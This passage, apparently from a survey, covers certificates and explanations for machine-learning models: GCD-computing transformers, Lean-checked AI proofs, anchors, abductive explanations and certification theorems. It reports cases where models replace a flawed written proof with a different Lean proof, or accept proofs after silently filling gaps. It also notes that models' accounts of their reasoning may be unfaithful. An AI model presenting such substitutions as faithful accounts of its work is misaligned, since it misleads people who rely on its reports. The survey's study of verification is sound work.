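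The network could have worked out the coefficients internally before writing the GCD, then used them for both the GCD and the proof. The results give some reason to doubt that it generally does. The network trained only on answers is right 99.8% of the time, though its training data contained no coefficients. After plain Transcript Learning, the network writes the correct GCD followed by an invalid proof for 38.5% of pairs. If it got those answers from valid coefficients, it must have found the coefficients and then failed to write them down.

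A more direct test would be to look for values inside the network that carry the coefficients, change them just before the model writes the GCD, and see whether the GCD changes too. Amit and colleagues' experiments measure correctness and verifiability, which is enough for their purpose of letting users trust an answer.

### A rule that predicts right and wrong answers

Charton studied how a network's answers depend on its inputs. He trained transformers on pairs of numbers up to a million, written in various bases. Base 10 uses the digits 0 to 9, and base 2 uses only 0 and 1. Three rules describe the answers in his first experiments:

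1. The network gives the same answer to almost all pairs (99.9%) that have the same GCD.
2. The GCDs it gets right are products of primes that divide the base.
3. For any pair, it answers with the largest of these GCDs that divides the true one.

The network learns a list of numbers and answers with the largest one that divides both inputs. In base 2, the list is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. In base 10, it contains each of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 multiplied by each of 1, 5 and 25.

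The base matters because a number's last digits show whether some divisors go into it. In base 10, for example, a number that ends in 0 or 5 is divisible by 5. In base 2, the zeros at the end of a number show how many times one can halve it without a remainder. Charton interprets the base-2 network as counting the zeros at the end of each input, taking the smaller count, and outputting 2 raised to that power.

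In base 2, 8 is 1000 and 12 is 1100. They end in three zeros and two zeros, so the rule gives 2² = 4, which is correct, and the certificate 4 = 12 − 8 passes. But counting zeros involves no subtraction or coefficients. Charton notes that the procedure his networks learn is unrelated to Euclid's algorithm. If a separate routine attached Bézout coefficients to this network's answer, they would be valid but not the reason for the answer, like the odd cycle from the node-counting program.

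In base 2, 7 is 111, which ends in no zeros, and 14 is 1110, which ends in one zero, so the rule gives 2⁰ = 1. The true GCD is 7. The rule explains the mistake, since 1 is the only number on the list that divides both inputs. No certificate for this answer can pass, because 7z₀ + 14z₁ is always a multiple of 7, so it never equals 1. The correct answer has a certificate, 7 = 14 − 7, but it can't explain why the network answered 1.

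In base 7, the rule gets the other pair wrong:

| Inputs | Base | Digits | Answer by the rule | Certificate for that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 12 | 2 | 1000 and 1100 | 4 | 4 = 12 − 8 |
| 8 and 12 | 7 | 11 and 15 | 1 | None |
| 7 and 14 | 2 | 111 and 1110 | 1 | None |
| 7 and 14 | 7 | 10 and 20 | 7 | 7 = 14 − 7 |

The GCD of two numbers, and therefore its certificate, is the same in every base, so the certificate can't explain why changing the base changes a network's answer. Amit and colleagues trained networks in 68 bases, and those whose base had more distinct prime factors wrote valid proofs for a few percentage points more of their answers.

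Charton's rule meets Woodward's requirement that an explanation support claims about what would have been different. If we replace 12 with 16 in the base-2 example, the answer should change from 4 to 8. If we replace 14 with 28, the answer for 7 and 28 should still be 1.

The rule also predicts how accurate the network will be. The probability that two large random numbers have GCD k is about 6/(π²k²), or 61% for k = 1. The probabilities for the seven numbers on the base-2 list add up to about 81%, and Charton measured an accuracy of 81.6%.

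### How far the rule reaches

Charton's networks differed from those of Amit and colleagues in architecture, range of numbers and training data, and Amit and colleagues used base 210 in their main experiment. When Charton also made small inputs more common in training, his networks added small primes and their products to the list, and the rule still held with the longer list. Something similar may be true of the network that writes proofs, but someone would have to check whether its wrong answers follow the rule.

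Even for Charton's own networks, the rule is an input–output explanation, because he infers it from their answers alone, without looking at the parameters. He writes that his experiments reveal the algorithms the networks implement. The experiments do rule out many algorithms, including any that always gives the correct GCD. But a network that counts zeros would give the same answers as one that works out the true GCD and then finds the largest listed number that divides it. Charton also got similar results from LSTMs and GRUs, two types of recurrent network that are built differently from transformers, so the same pattern of answers doesn't require the same internal structure.

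The rule also depends on the training data. A base-10 network that hasn't learned to test for divisibility by 3 or 7 can't distinguish pairs whose GCDs are 1, 3, 7 and 9. Among random pairs, a GCD of 1 is by far the most common of these, so 1 is the best single answer for the whole group. In each group, the smallest GCD is also the most common, which helps explain why training leads to the rule.

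Charton tested this by making every GCD from 1 to 100 equally common in training. The base-10 network still sorted pairs into the same groups, but its answer for each group kept changing. After one round of training, it answered 1 for the group that includes GCDs of 1, 3, 7 and 9. After the next round, its answers were split between 11 and 19, and after another it answered 73. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% and then 4%. One could still predict which pairs would get the same answer, but not what that answer would be.

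Even this partial rule failed in base 1000. After 400 rounds of training, the network gave 18 different answers to pairs in the group that includes 1, and Charton describes its predictions as no longer explainable. It kept improving, though, and by round 740 it correctly predicted 95 of the GCDs from 1 to 100. Every correct answer has a Bézout certificate, even though no known rule predicts the network's answers.

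### Later work on proofs and models

Amit and colleagues presented their paper at NeurIPS 2025 under the title *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. They say developers have since widely adopted a version of checker feedback, known as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, to train large language models. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) applies interactive proofs to AI safety, using a type in which an honest prover can also run efficiently.

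*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) uses interactive proofs to certify statistics about a whole model, such as its accuracy or its fairness between groups. The prover is usually the model's owner, and the checker is an auditor who lacks the resources for a full evaluation. In the paper's simplest version, the auditor chooses a random sample of inputs and the owner reports whether the model got each one right. The auditor checks that these reports match the claimed accuracy and then re-evaluates a few of the inputs.

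Suppose the owner claims 90% accuracy and the truth is 80%. On a large sample, the owner would have to lie on roughly one input in ten. If the auditor re-evaluates 30 inputs at random, the chance of missing every lie is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. To detect a gap of size g, the auditor needs a number of evaluations proportional to 1/g² without the owner's help, but proportional to 1/g with it. Couteau and colleagues' protocol needs equally few evaluations and reduces how much data the two sides exchange.

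Such a proof would certify a statistic, and a correct statistic can leave out a lot. Charton's base-30 network was right on 94.7% of random pairs, although it could correctly predict only 27 of the GCDs from 1 to 100. An auditor could certify the 94.7% without noticing this. Certifying accuracy on a test with equal numbers of pairs for each GCD would expose the problem, but the auditor would still need experiments like Charton's to find out what the network predicts for the GCDs it gets wrong.

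## Machine-checked proofs of theorems found by AI

The Bézout checker only works for greatest common divisors, but proof assistants can check a proof of almost any theorem once someone has written the proof in a formal language. AI companies now publish proofs in one of these languages, Lean, alongside mathematics that their models produce. An accepted Lean proof is the strongest output-level certificate in use.

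### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a proof as an object that people or programs build from smaller proofs. For example, the theorem that if 4 divides a and 4 divides b, then 4 divides a + b works like a function. It takes a proof that 4 divides a and a proof that 4 divides b, and returns a proof that 4 divides a + b. Given proofs that 4 divides 8 and that 4 divides 12, it returns a proof that 4 divides 20. If the second input is a proof that 3 divides 12, Lean rejects the step because that input is the wrong kind of proof.

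A long proof consists of many steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that the inputs to each one are of the right kind. Authors usually leave the routine steps to tactics, which are programs that search for them. A tactic may be full of bugs, but the kernel checks whatever it produces, so a bug can waste time but can't let a false theorem through. The same is true of an AI model that writes Lean. Users have to trust the kernel, but they can also run a second one written by someone else. Lean's timeline for 2026 includes a public benchmark for such independent checkers.

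If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, the assumptions Lean starts from. An author can cheat by adding an axiom that assumes the theorem, or by writing "sorry", a keyword that lets Lean process a file with a gap in it. Both are easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom a proof relies on, and the list also shows any use of "sorry".

### When the formal statement is not the intended one

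Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. They write the statement in Lean as "for every N, there are primes p and q, both larger than N, that differ by at most 2". A human reader assumes that p and q are different, but the statement allows them to be the same prime, so it follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. A model could prove it in a few lines, and Lean's kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would not show that there are infinitely many twin primes.

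Lean's own conventions can also mislead. In its natural numbers, which have no negatives, 2 − 3 equals 0.

No kernel can detect a mismatch between a formal statement and what its author meant, because the intended meaning is not part of its input. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a test set of 68 problems, 50 of which already had formal statements from a Google project. Epoch AI had an AI write the other 18 and warns that they may contain errors because its staff are not Lean experts. GasStationManager's *Updates* (2026), a blog post on AI-written Lean proofs, recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and having a program confirm that the finished proofs match them. This leaves a person much less to read, but that person must know both Lean and the subject.

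### What OpenAI formalised

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure that used, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

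About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to OpenAI repository figures reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* gives a count of 300, which agrees with that percentage if it is out of 722. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that some results without a Lean proof may be wrong. It was more careful in August, when it released ten results, each with a Lean proof. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company took responsibility for the correctness of those manuscripts and proofs.

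Within a day of the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said the company should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven notable, and only one had a Lean proof. Infobae also reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects errors, possibly serious, among those that Lean has not checked.

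Other complaints were about readability. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said that a senior colleague had tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A Lean proof would have confirmed that the result was right without making the paper clearer.

When a manuscript has no Lean proof, having a language model read it is a quick alternative. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models on competition-level proofs that human experts had graded. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model accepts correct proofs and how often it rejects flawed ones. The averages ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%. These figures may not apply to the manuscripts, because OpenAI has since released stronger models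 and research-level proofs are harder to judge. Unlike the kernel's verdict, a language model's would still have no guarantee that covers every wrong proof.

In one common failure in the study, a model came across a gap in a proof, filled it with its own argument, and then accepted the proof. The same thing can happen when a model translates a written proof into Lean.

### A written proof and its Lean version

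A month before the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. It published a written proof that they can, along with Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the paper's results.

The two do not match, according to Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They first show the problem with a small example. The theorem is that

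p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 this product is −1, but p(0) is 1. They asked ChatGPT to write the argument as a Lean proof, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Anyone who took Lean's acceptance as a check of the original argument would have believed a false factorisation.

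In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the derivatives of one function up to order m using the derivatives of another up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it proves something weaker. For a second estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code therefore gives no assurance that the written proof is right, though they do not claim that the proof is wrong. A mathematician who used the m + 4 bound in other work would be relying on a claim that the code doesn't prove.

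They attribute the mismatch between the written proof and the Lean proof to how the Lean code is produced. A model drafts a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, Lean checks it, and the model revises until Lean accepts. No step tests whether the Lean proof still follows the original reasoning. If the written argument is wrong, the model can only succeed by finding another one.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. People can still compare a particular paper with its Lean code, as Bastounis and colleagues did, though they found the work slow and delicate.

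According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is true, but the certificate is for a different argument from the one in the paper, like the valid odd cycle attached by a program that had only counted nodes.

### Why a theorem is true

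Mathematicians are still working through the Navier–Stokes paper, even though Lean has accepted a proof of the theorem, because they want to know why the theorem is true. Philosophers have long asked why some proofs show this better than others.

A standard example is that the first n odd numbers add up to n². For n = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One proof uses induction. The claim holds for n = 1, because 1 = 1². If it holds for k, the next odd number is 2k + 1, and

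k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)²,

so it also holds for k + 1, and therefore for every n.

The other proof uses a square grid of dots. It starts with the dot in one corner. An L-shape of 3 dots wrapped around that dot makes a 2 × 2 square, an L of 5 more makes it 3 × 3, and an L of 7 makes it 4 × 4. Each L has one dot for every row of the square it wraps around, one for every column, and one in the corner, so the Ls contain successive odd numbers of dots, and together with the first dot they fill the square.

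Many people feel that only the second proof, the grid, explains the result. It shows where the square comes from, whereas the induction requires us to know n² from the start and then confirms it with algebra.

Mark Steiner's account of the difference, in *Mathematical Explanation* (1978), is that an explanatory proof depends on a property that characterises something in the theorem, and that replacing that thing with a related one, while keeping the idea of the proof, yields a related theorem. The L-shapes pass this test. If we replace the square with a cube, the Ls become shells of 1, 7, 19 and 37 small cubes, and the first n shells add up to n³. For example, 1 + 7 + 19 = 27.

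Marc Lange argued in 2009 that proofs by induction are generally not explanatory. One could instead start the induction at n = 5, by checking that 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25, and then work up to larger numbers and down to smaller ones. If the usual induction explains the theorem, this one should too. But then the cases n = 1 and n = 5 would each help to explain the other, and explanations should not be circular. Alan Baker replied in 2010 that the two inductions are not equally good, because the one that starts at 5 is needlessly complicated. Lange later suggested that a proof explains a striking feature of a theorem when it traces that feature to a similar one in the set-up. Here the striking feature is that the sums are always perfect squares, and the grid is a square.

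A formal version of the grid argument can do without the induction step, though one might see the grid as only a picture of that step, since each L adds 2k + 1 dots. The dot in row r and column c belongs to the L whose number is the larger of r and c. L number m has m dots in its row and m in its column, with the corner counted twice, so it has 2m − 1 dots in total. Adding up the Ls and multiplying rows by columns are then two ways to count the same dots.

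Lean would accept either proof. Unlike a pass label on a CT image, a Lean proof contains a full argument, so someone who can follow it may learn why the theorem is true. Whether they do depends on which proof the model found and how readable it is.

### Why the model produced this proof

Even a proof that fully explains why a theorem is true doesn't explain why a model wrote that proof. The model may have tried the proof's approach first, tried it only after a hundred other ideas had failed, or reproduced it from its training data.

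In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Hubert and colleagues described how AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, finds proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems after people had translated them into Lean. At each point in a proof, a neural network generates possible tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. A search program tries the promising tactics, Lean computes what remains to be proved after each one, and the search continues until nothing remains. Training favours proofs with fewer steps.

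AlphaProof writes in Lean from the start, so its proof and its certificate are the same, and the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes case can't arise. A record of the search can also explain some of the system's choices. Suppose the network gives tactic A a probability of 0.7, B 0.2 and C 0.01. A leads to a dead end, and B then completes the proof. The record explains why the proof begins with B and not A, which one could test by removing B and running the search again. But it doesn't explain why the network ranked C so low, though C might have led to a shorter or more illuminating proof. That ranking comes from billions of learned parameters, and publishing the search procedure doesn't explain what they compute.

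For the 722 manuscripts, even the outer procedure is largely private. OpenAI did not publish its prompts or name the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families. These give some evidence of how the model reached its results, but a model's account of its own reasoning may not be faithful. In the name of open science, Sutherland has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Those problems would also help anyone looking for an input–output explanation, since Charton's rule for greatest common divisors came from wrong answers as well as right ones.

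### Turning certificates into prose

Most people can't read formal certificates, so it would be useful to have a program translate them into plain language and a way to check that the meaning hasn't changed. In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) propose counting a translation as faithful if the certificate can be rebuilt from the translation alone.

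Their certificates concern financial compliance procedures. One kind proves that a procedure can reach a certain state by listing a path to it. Suppose the path is draft, review, approved, paid. One network turns this into a sentence, a second network turns the sentence back into a certificate, and a program compares the two certificates. It computes

soundness = (facts in both certificates) / (facts in the rebuilt certificate).

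"Soundness" has a different meaning here than it does for checkers. If the sentence adds an invented state, "escalated", four of the five states in the rebuilt certificate are genuine, so the score is 4/5. If the sentence leaves out "review", all three rebuilt states are genuine, so the score is 1, but completeness, a separate measure, would be 3/4.

On 420 test certificates, 90.0% of the system's texts passed the soundness test, compared with 76.1% for the best pair of general-purpose language models. The system's best single setting reached only 61.7%. The rest of the gain came from choosing among several settings, partly with the rebuilding test. Some of the gain may therefore reflect texts that suit the second network better than they suit human readers.

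The test also misses anything that the certificate format cannot express. If the sentence also said that the payment went through "because the manager was careless", the second network could not express this claim in the certificate format, and the score would stay the same.

Even a faithful text would describe only the certificate, not the search that produced it. The certificate gives a path from draft to paid in the compliance procedure, and a clear sentence about that path could help an auditor see how a payment gets through. But programs that search for the path in different orders could return the same certificate, which the networks would turn into the same sentence.

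## Input features that are enough to fix a classifier's answer

In complexity theory and in some work on explainable AI, a "certificate" is instead a set of input features that settles a model's answer whatever values the other features take. Proponents of these certificates call them explanations. If a classifier approves every loan applicant with a high income, then income alone is a certificate for a high earner's approval. The approval may still be a bad decision, because the certificate describes how the classifier behaves, not whether the applicant will repay.

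### Two votes out of three

Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, give the standard definition for a function f that takes n inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. A set S of input positions is a certificate for f's answer on x if

f(y) = f(x) for every y that agrees with x on S.

The certificate complexity of a classifier f at an input x is the size of the smallest set of features whose values in x are enough to fix f's answer. The certificate complexity of f is the largest of these sizes over all inputs.

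The majority function of three inputs returns whichever value at least two of them have. On (1, 1, 0) it returns 1. If we hold the first two inputs at 1, the function returns 1 whether the third is 0 or 1, so these two inputs are a certificate. The first input alone is not enough, because (1, 0, 0) gives 0. Among any three inputs, two must agree, and those two form a certificate. A single input is never enough, because the other two could both have the opposite value, so the certificate complexity is 2.

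A user can check an odd cycle with only the graph, but needs the model to check this kind of certificate, because the claim covers inputs that nobody has given the model. There are two inputs to try for the majority function, but 2²⁰, or about a million, for a classifier with 30 binary features, 10 of them fixed.

Wrong answers have these certificates too. Charton's base-2 network answers 1 for the greatest common divisor of 7 and 14, which is 7, so no Bézout coefficients can support its answer. Suppose that his rule held without exception and that we treat each binary digit as a feature. The last digit of 7 is 1, so the number has no zeros at its end, and the network would answer 1 whatever the other digits of the two numbers were. That digit is therefore a certificate for the wrong answer, and it helps explain the mistake.

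So these certificates support some of the "what if" claims that Woodward requires, and the claims are about the model. They mostly concern changes that don't affect the answer. If no feature can be dropped from a certificate, it also gives some information about changes that do. For each feature in it, changing that feature, perhaps along with features outside the certificate, can change the answer. In the majority example, dropping the second input from the certificate allows (1, 0, 0), which has a different answer.

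### Anchors

A model may have rare exceptions that force an exact certificate to be very large. In 2018 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed anchors, which are conditions that are almost always enough to fix the model's answer. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the method, gives the example condition that a person's education went no further than high school. An anchor's precision is the probability that a random input meeting its conditions gets the same answer as the original. Its coverage is the share of inputs that meet the conditions. In *A Sea of Words* (2022), an anchor for a positive restaurant review consists of four words and has precision 0.97 and coverage 0.12.

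Suppose each input to the majority function is equally likely to be 0 or 1. For the input (1, 1, 0), holding the first value at 1 gives a precision of 3/4, because the answer changes only when both other values are 0. Now suppose that in some dataset the second value copies the first 98% of the time. The precision rises to at least 0.98, although the function hasn't changed. An anchor therefore reflects both the model and the data, and the anchor alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

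Programs estimate precision by sampling. According to *MAnchors* (2025), the method looks for the rule with the most coverage among those that reach a precision threshold with high probability. With a threshold of 0.95, the classifier may give a different answer on up to one in 20 inputs that fit the rule, even when the estimate is right. The estimate also has a small chance of being too high.

The search for an anchor is greedy, adding whichever condition helps most at each step. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, point out that such a search can return a large share of all the features when two would be enough. Suppose a model has 100 binary features and returns 1 exactly when two of them, i and j, differ. Fixing both determines the answer, but fixing only one leaves both answers equally likely. Fixing i or j alone therefore helps no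 more than fixing any of the other 98, and a greedy search that breaks ties at random would pick about 34 features, on average, by the time it reached either one.

Blanc, Lange and Tan's algorithm repeatedly adds the feature that, once fixed, makes the answer least sensitive to random noise in the rest. Suppose the answer changes when exactly one of features i and j flips. If each free feature flips with a probability of 10%, the answer changes 18% of the time. Fixing i lowers this to 10%, while fixing an irrelevant feature leaves it at 18%, so the algorithm picks i or j first and then the other. The three researchers prove that for most inputs the algorithm returns a set with a small error, and that the bound on the set's size does not grow with the number of features. But the proof treats the features as independent coin tosses, which real data rarely resemble, and a user's input may be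 one of the exceptions.

### Counting queries

The number of inputs a program must try before it can return an exact certificate depends heavily on the function. In a monotone function, changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from 1 to 0. An old algorithm by Angluin can certify any answer of such a function by trying n inputs, where n is the number of features.

For the majority function on (1, 1, 1), the algorithm starts with all three inputs in the set. It queries (0, 1, 1) to test whether it can drop the first input, gets 1, and drops it. It then queries (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), gets 0 both times, and keeps the other two. One query per input is enough because the majority function is monotone. If it returns 1 when every input outside the set is 0, it also returns 1 for any other values of those inputs.

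Blanc, Koch and colleagues found an algorithm for monotone functions whose number of queries grows as k⁸ log n, where k is the certificate complexity. They prove that no algorithm can do better than about k log n. The gain over Angluin's algorithm is mostly theoretical, because with k = 3 the new algorithm needs fewer queries only above about 110,000 features, ignoring constants and taking logarithms to base 2.

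For functions in general, the number of queries needed to find a certificate of k features provably grows at least as fast as 2ᵏ, so a certificate of 30 features could take a billion queries. Neural networks need not be monotone, so researchers who want exact certificates for them use the networks' parameters instead of treating the networks as black boxes.

### Abductive explanations of neural networks

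Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and others who work on logic-based explanation call such certificates abductive explanations. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes Ignatiev's method, in which a program writes the network as a set of linear constraints. The program starts with all the features fixed and frees them one at a time. Each time, a solver looks for values of the free features that would change the answer. If there are none, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the program fixes it again.

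In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) demonstrate a quicker check on a toy network with three inputs. They hold the second and third inputs at 1 and let the first vary between 0 and 1. A hidden neuron that computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ must then lie between 3 and 5. Passing these ranges through the network puts the score for class 1 between 15 and 22 and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55, so the network chooses class 2 whatever the first input is.

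These ranges can be wider than the real ones. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a program that bounds the two terms separately gets a range from −1 to 1. A checker that uses such ranges is sound, but it may reject a set of features that is enough, and the explanation then includes features it doesn't need.

Exact checks avoid this, but deciding whether one set suffices is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. The program also has to repeat the check for every feature. The result is a minimal set, meaning that no feature can be dropped from it, but a different set may be smaller. Finding the smallest set is harder still. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that it can take exponentially many of these checks.

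An exception is a network that adds up a separate score for each feature. Suppose the total is 5 above the threshold for approval, and that freeing each of four features could lower it by at most 1, 2, 3 and 6 respectively. Freeing the first two lowers the total by at most 3, which keeps it above the threshold, but freeing any three could lower it by 6 or more. The other two features therefore form a smallest certificate. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the general difficulty returns if the network also has terms that depend on small groups of features.

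These methods can handle only small networks. *VeriX* (2022) describes earlier work on networks with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons that told two handwritten digits apart. By 2025 Bassan and colleagues could explain classifiers of digits, everyday objects and traffic signs. They sped up the checks by merging neurons that behave alike, which cut the average time per traffic sign from six and a half hours to just under three.

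In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) report what they believe are the first formal explanations for a residual network trained on photographs of objects. The network has five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and its largest layer has 102,400 weights. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it, so the explanations come from range-based checks and may not be minimal.

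Each photograph has 1,024 pixels. The full procedure freed 241 of them on average, and one of its steps, tested separately, freed 476, so between about half and three quarters of the image stayed in the explanation. The free pixels could change only slightly, by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. A certificate from the full procedure therefore guarantees that the class stays the same if about 783 pixels stay fixed and the rest change by an amount people would hardly notice. It does not cover what the network would do if someone replaced the background. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), which introduces a faster version of VeriX, suggests judging explanations by their usefulness to people as well as their size.

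Anchors are much faster to compute, at about a second per image in Bassan and colleagues' tests. But only 25% of the anchors for digits, 3% for objects and 17% for traffic signs were provably sufficient. This test is harsh because anchors are designed only for high precision, and one that holds 97% of the time still fails. The results do show that users shouldn't read an anchor as a guarantee.

### Several sets, and inputs that never occur

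Suppose a loan classifier approves anyone with a high income and also anyone who has both savings and a guarantor. An applicant has all three. If the program removes income first, it returns savings and a guarantor, which are enough for approval. If it removes savings first, it returns income alone. Both sets are minimal and both guarantees are true, but an applicant who sees only one gets an incomplete account. An applicant told only "income" might wrongly think that losing her job would have meant losing the loan. Blanc, Lange and Tan note that a classifier with d features can have one minimal set of size 1 and another of size d − 1. A list of all the minimal sets would give the applicant the full account, but it can be very long.

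A guarantee over all inputs also covers impossible ones. Suppose another classifier approves everyone with a high income, except people who are under 20 and have worked for more than 30 years. No such people exist. For a high earner aged 45 who has worked for 10 years, income alone is not an exact certificate, because age and years of work are left free and could take those impossible values. The certificate has to include one of them, though neither changes the classifier's answer for any real high earner.

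VeriX and its successors avoid most impossible inputs by allowing only small changes to the original, which is why the guarantee for the photographs is so limited. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) instead weights inputs by how likely they are in the data. An impossible applicant then gets no weight, but the explanation depends on the data as well as the model, as it does with anchors. It also depends on how well someone has modelled the data.

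Neither change removes a more basic limit, which is that a certificate doesn't show how a network computes its answer. A certificate is defined only in terms of the function f, so two networks that return the same answer on every input have exactly the same certificates, even if they use different algorithms. In Charton's base-2 case, a network that counts zeros would share all its certificates with one that starts from the true greatest common divisor. A solver may go through a network layer by layer to confirm a certificate, but the claim it confirms is about inputs and outputs, so the certificate is part of an input–output explanation. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) treats the precision of an anchor as a measure of faithfulness, but in a narrower sense than the one used here, because the anchor matches what the model returns, not how the model computes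 it.

### Scores instead of sets

*Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) contrasts anchors, which pick out a subset of the words in a text, with the widely used methods SHAP and LIME, which give every word a score. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's answers near the input and uses its weights as scores. SHAP reveals the features one by one, records how much each changes the expected answer, and averages over all orders. For the majority function on (1, 1, 0), with every input equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected answer starts at 1/2 and ends at 1, and the SHAP scores are 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6. The third input gets a score although it makes no difference once the other two are fixed and no minimal certificate contains it. One can object that the score marks an irrelevant feature as relevant, or reply that it measures something different from a certificate, since a vote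 of 0 does make a majority of 1 less likely when the other votes are unknown. Refaeli and colleagues also object that these methods usually rely on sampling and local approximations and so come without guarantees, but this doesn't apply to a function small enough to work out in full, as here.

### Certificates made of training examples

*Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) builds certificates from the training data instead of the input's features. A certificate for giving input x the label y is a subset of the labelled training examples. Every classifier in a chosen class that makes at most b mistakes on that subset must give x the label y.

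Suppose the classifiers divide a plane with a straight line and b is 0. If x lies inside a triangle whose corners are positive examples, then any line that puts all three corners on the positive side puts x there too. Three examples are enough, however large the training set is. Two triangles around x that share no corners allow for one wrong label, since a classifier that makes at most one mistake gets all the corners of at least one triangle right. Other classes need far more examples. If exactly one of 100 items is positive and the training data don't include item 100, certifying that item 100 is positive requires showing that the other 99 are negative.

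A certificate of this kind proves that the label is correct, provided that the true rule belongs to the chosen class and at most b of the training labels are wrong. It also partly explains the model's behavior, because any classifier in the class that fits these examples well enough had to label x this way, however it was trained. This resembles Sober's equilibrium explanation. However, the certificate doesn't identify the examples that the label depended on. If someone removed one corner of the triangle and retrained the model, it might still label x positive, either because x lies inside another triangle or because training happens to choose a line that leaves x positive.

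The chosen class also has to be restrictive. If it can fit every possible labelling, then for any new input, some member of the class fits all the training examples but gives that input the opposite label, so no new input has a certificate.

Flexibility also makes it hard to certify a whole model from examples. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) study how many labelled examples it takes to establish that a trained model equals its target function. They prove that for circuits of threshold gates with at least two layers, allowing one more gate can make this number grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and they prove a similar result for transformers. A threshold gate adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total is high enough, so a single gate can recognise one particular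 combination of inputs and switch the answer there. With 20 binary inputs, such an exception could occur at any of about a million combinations, and each example rules it out at only one.

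## Sound and compromised models that pass the same checks

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) base a theorem on an exception that no test example reaches, like the one an extra gate can add to a circuit. They conclude that tests of a model's predictions can't establish that it is trustworthy, and that a certifier must also examine how it reaches its decisions.

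### The separation theorem

The theorem is about certificates issued for a whole model before deployment. The certifier has inputs drawn from a certification distribution P, their true labels, and the model's predictions. Shakhovska and colleagues call anything computable from these a prediction-side certificate. Examples include accuracy and conformal coverage. A conformal method returns a set of possible labels for each input, and its coverage is how often that set contains the true label.

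By contrast, fidelity (F) is based on sensitivity, which is how much a model's score changes when one feature changes slightly. The model's profile lists the average size of this change for each feature, and F is the cosine similarity between that profile and a reference model's. F is 1 if the two profiles give the features the same relative importance and 0 if they have no important features in common.

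The theorem then states that for any β between 0 and 1 and any γ between 0 and 1/2, there are two models f and f′, a certification distribution P and a deployment distribution P′ such that

1. every prediction-side certificate has the same value for f and f′ on P,
2. F(f) = 1 and F(f′) ≤ 1 − β, and
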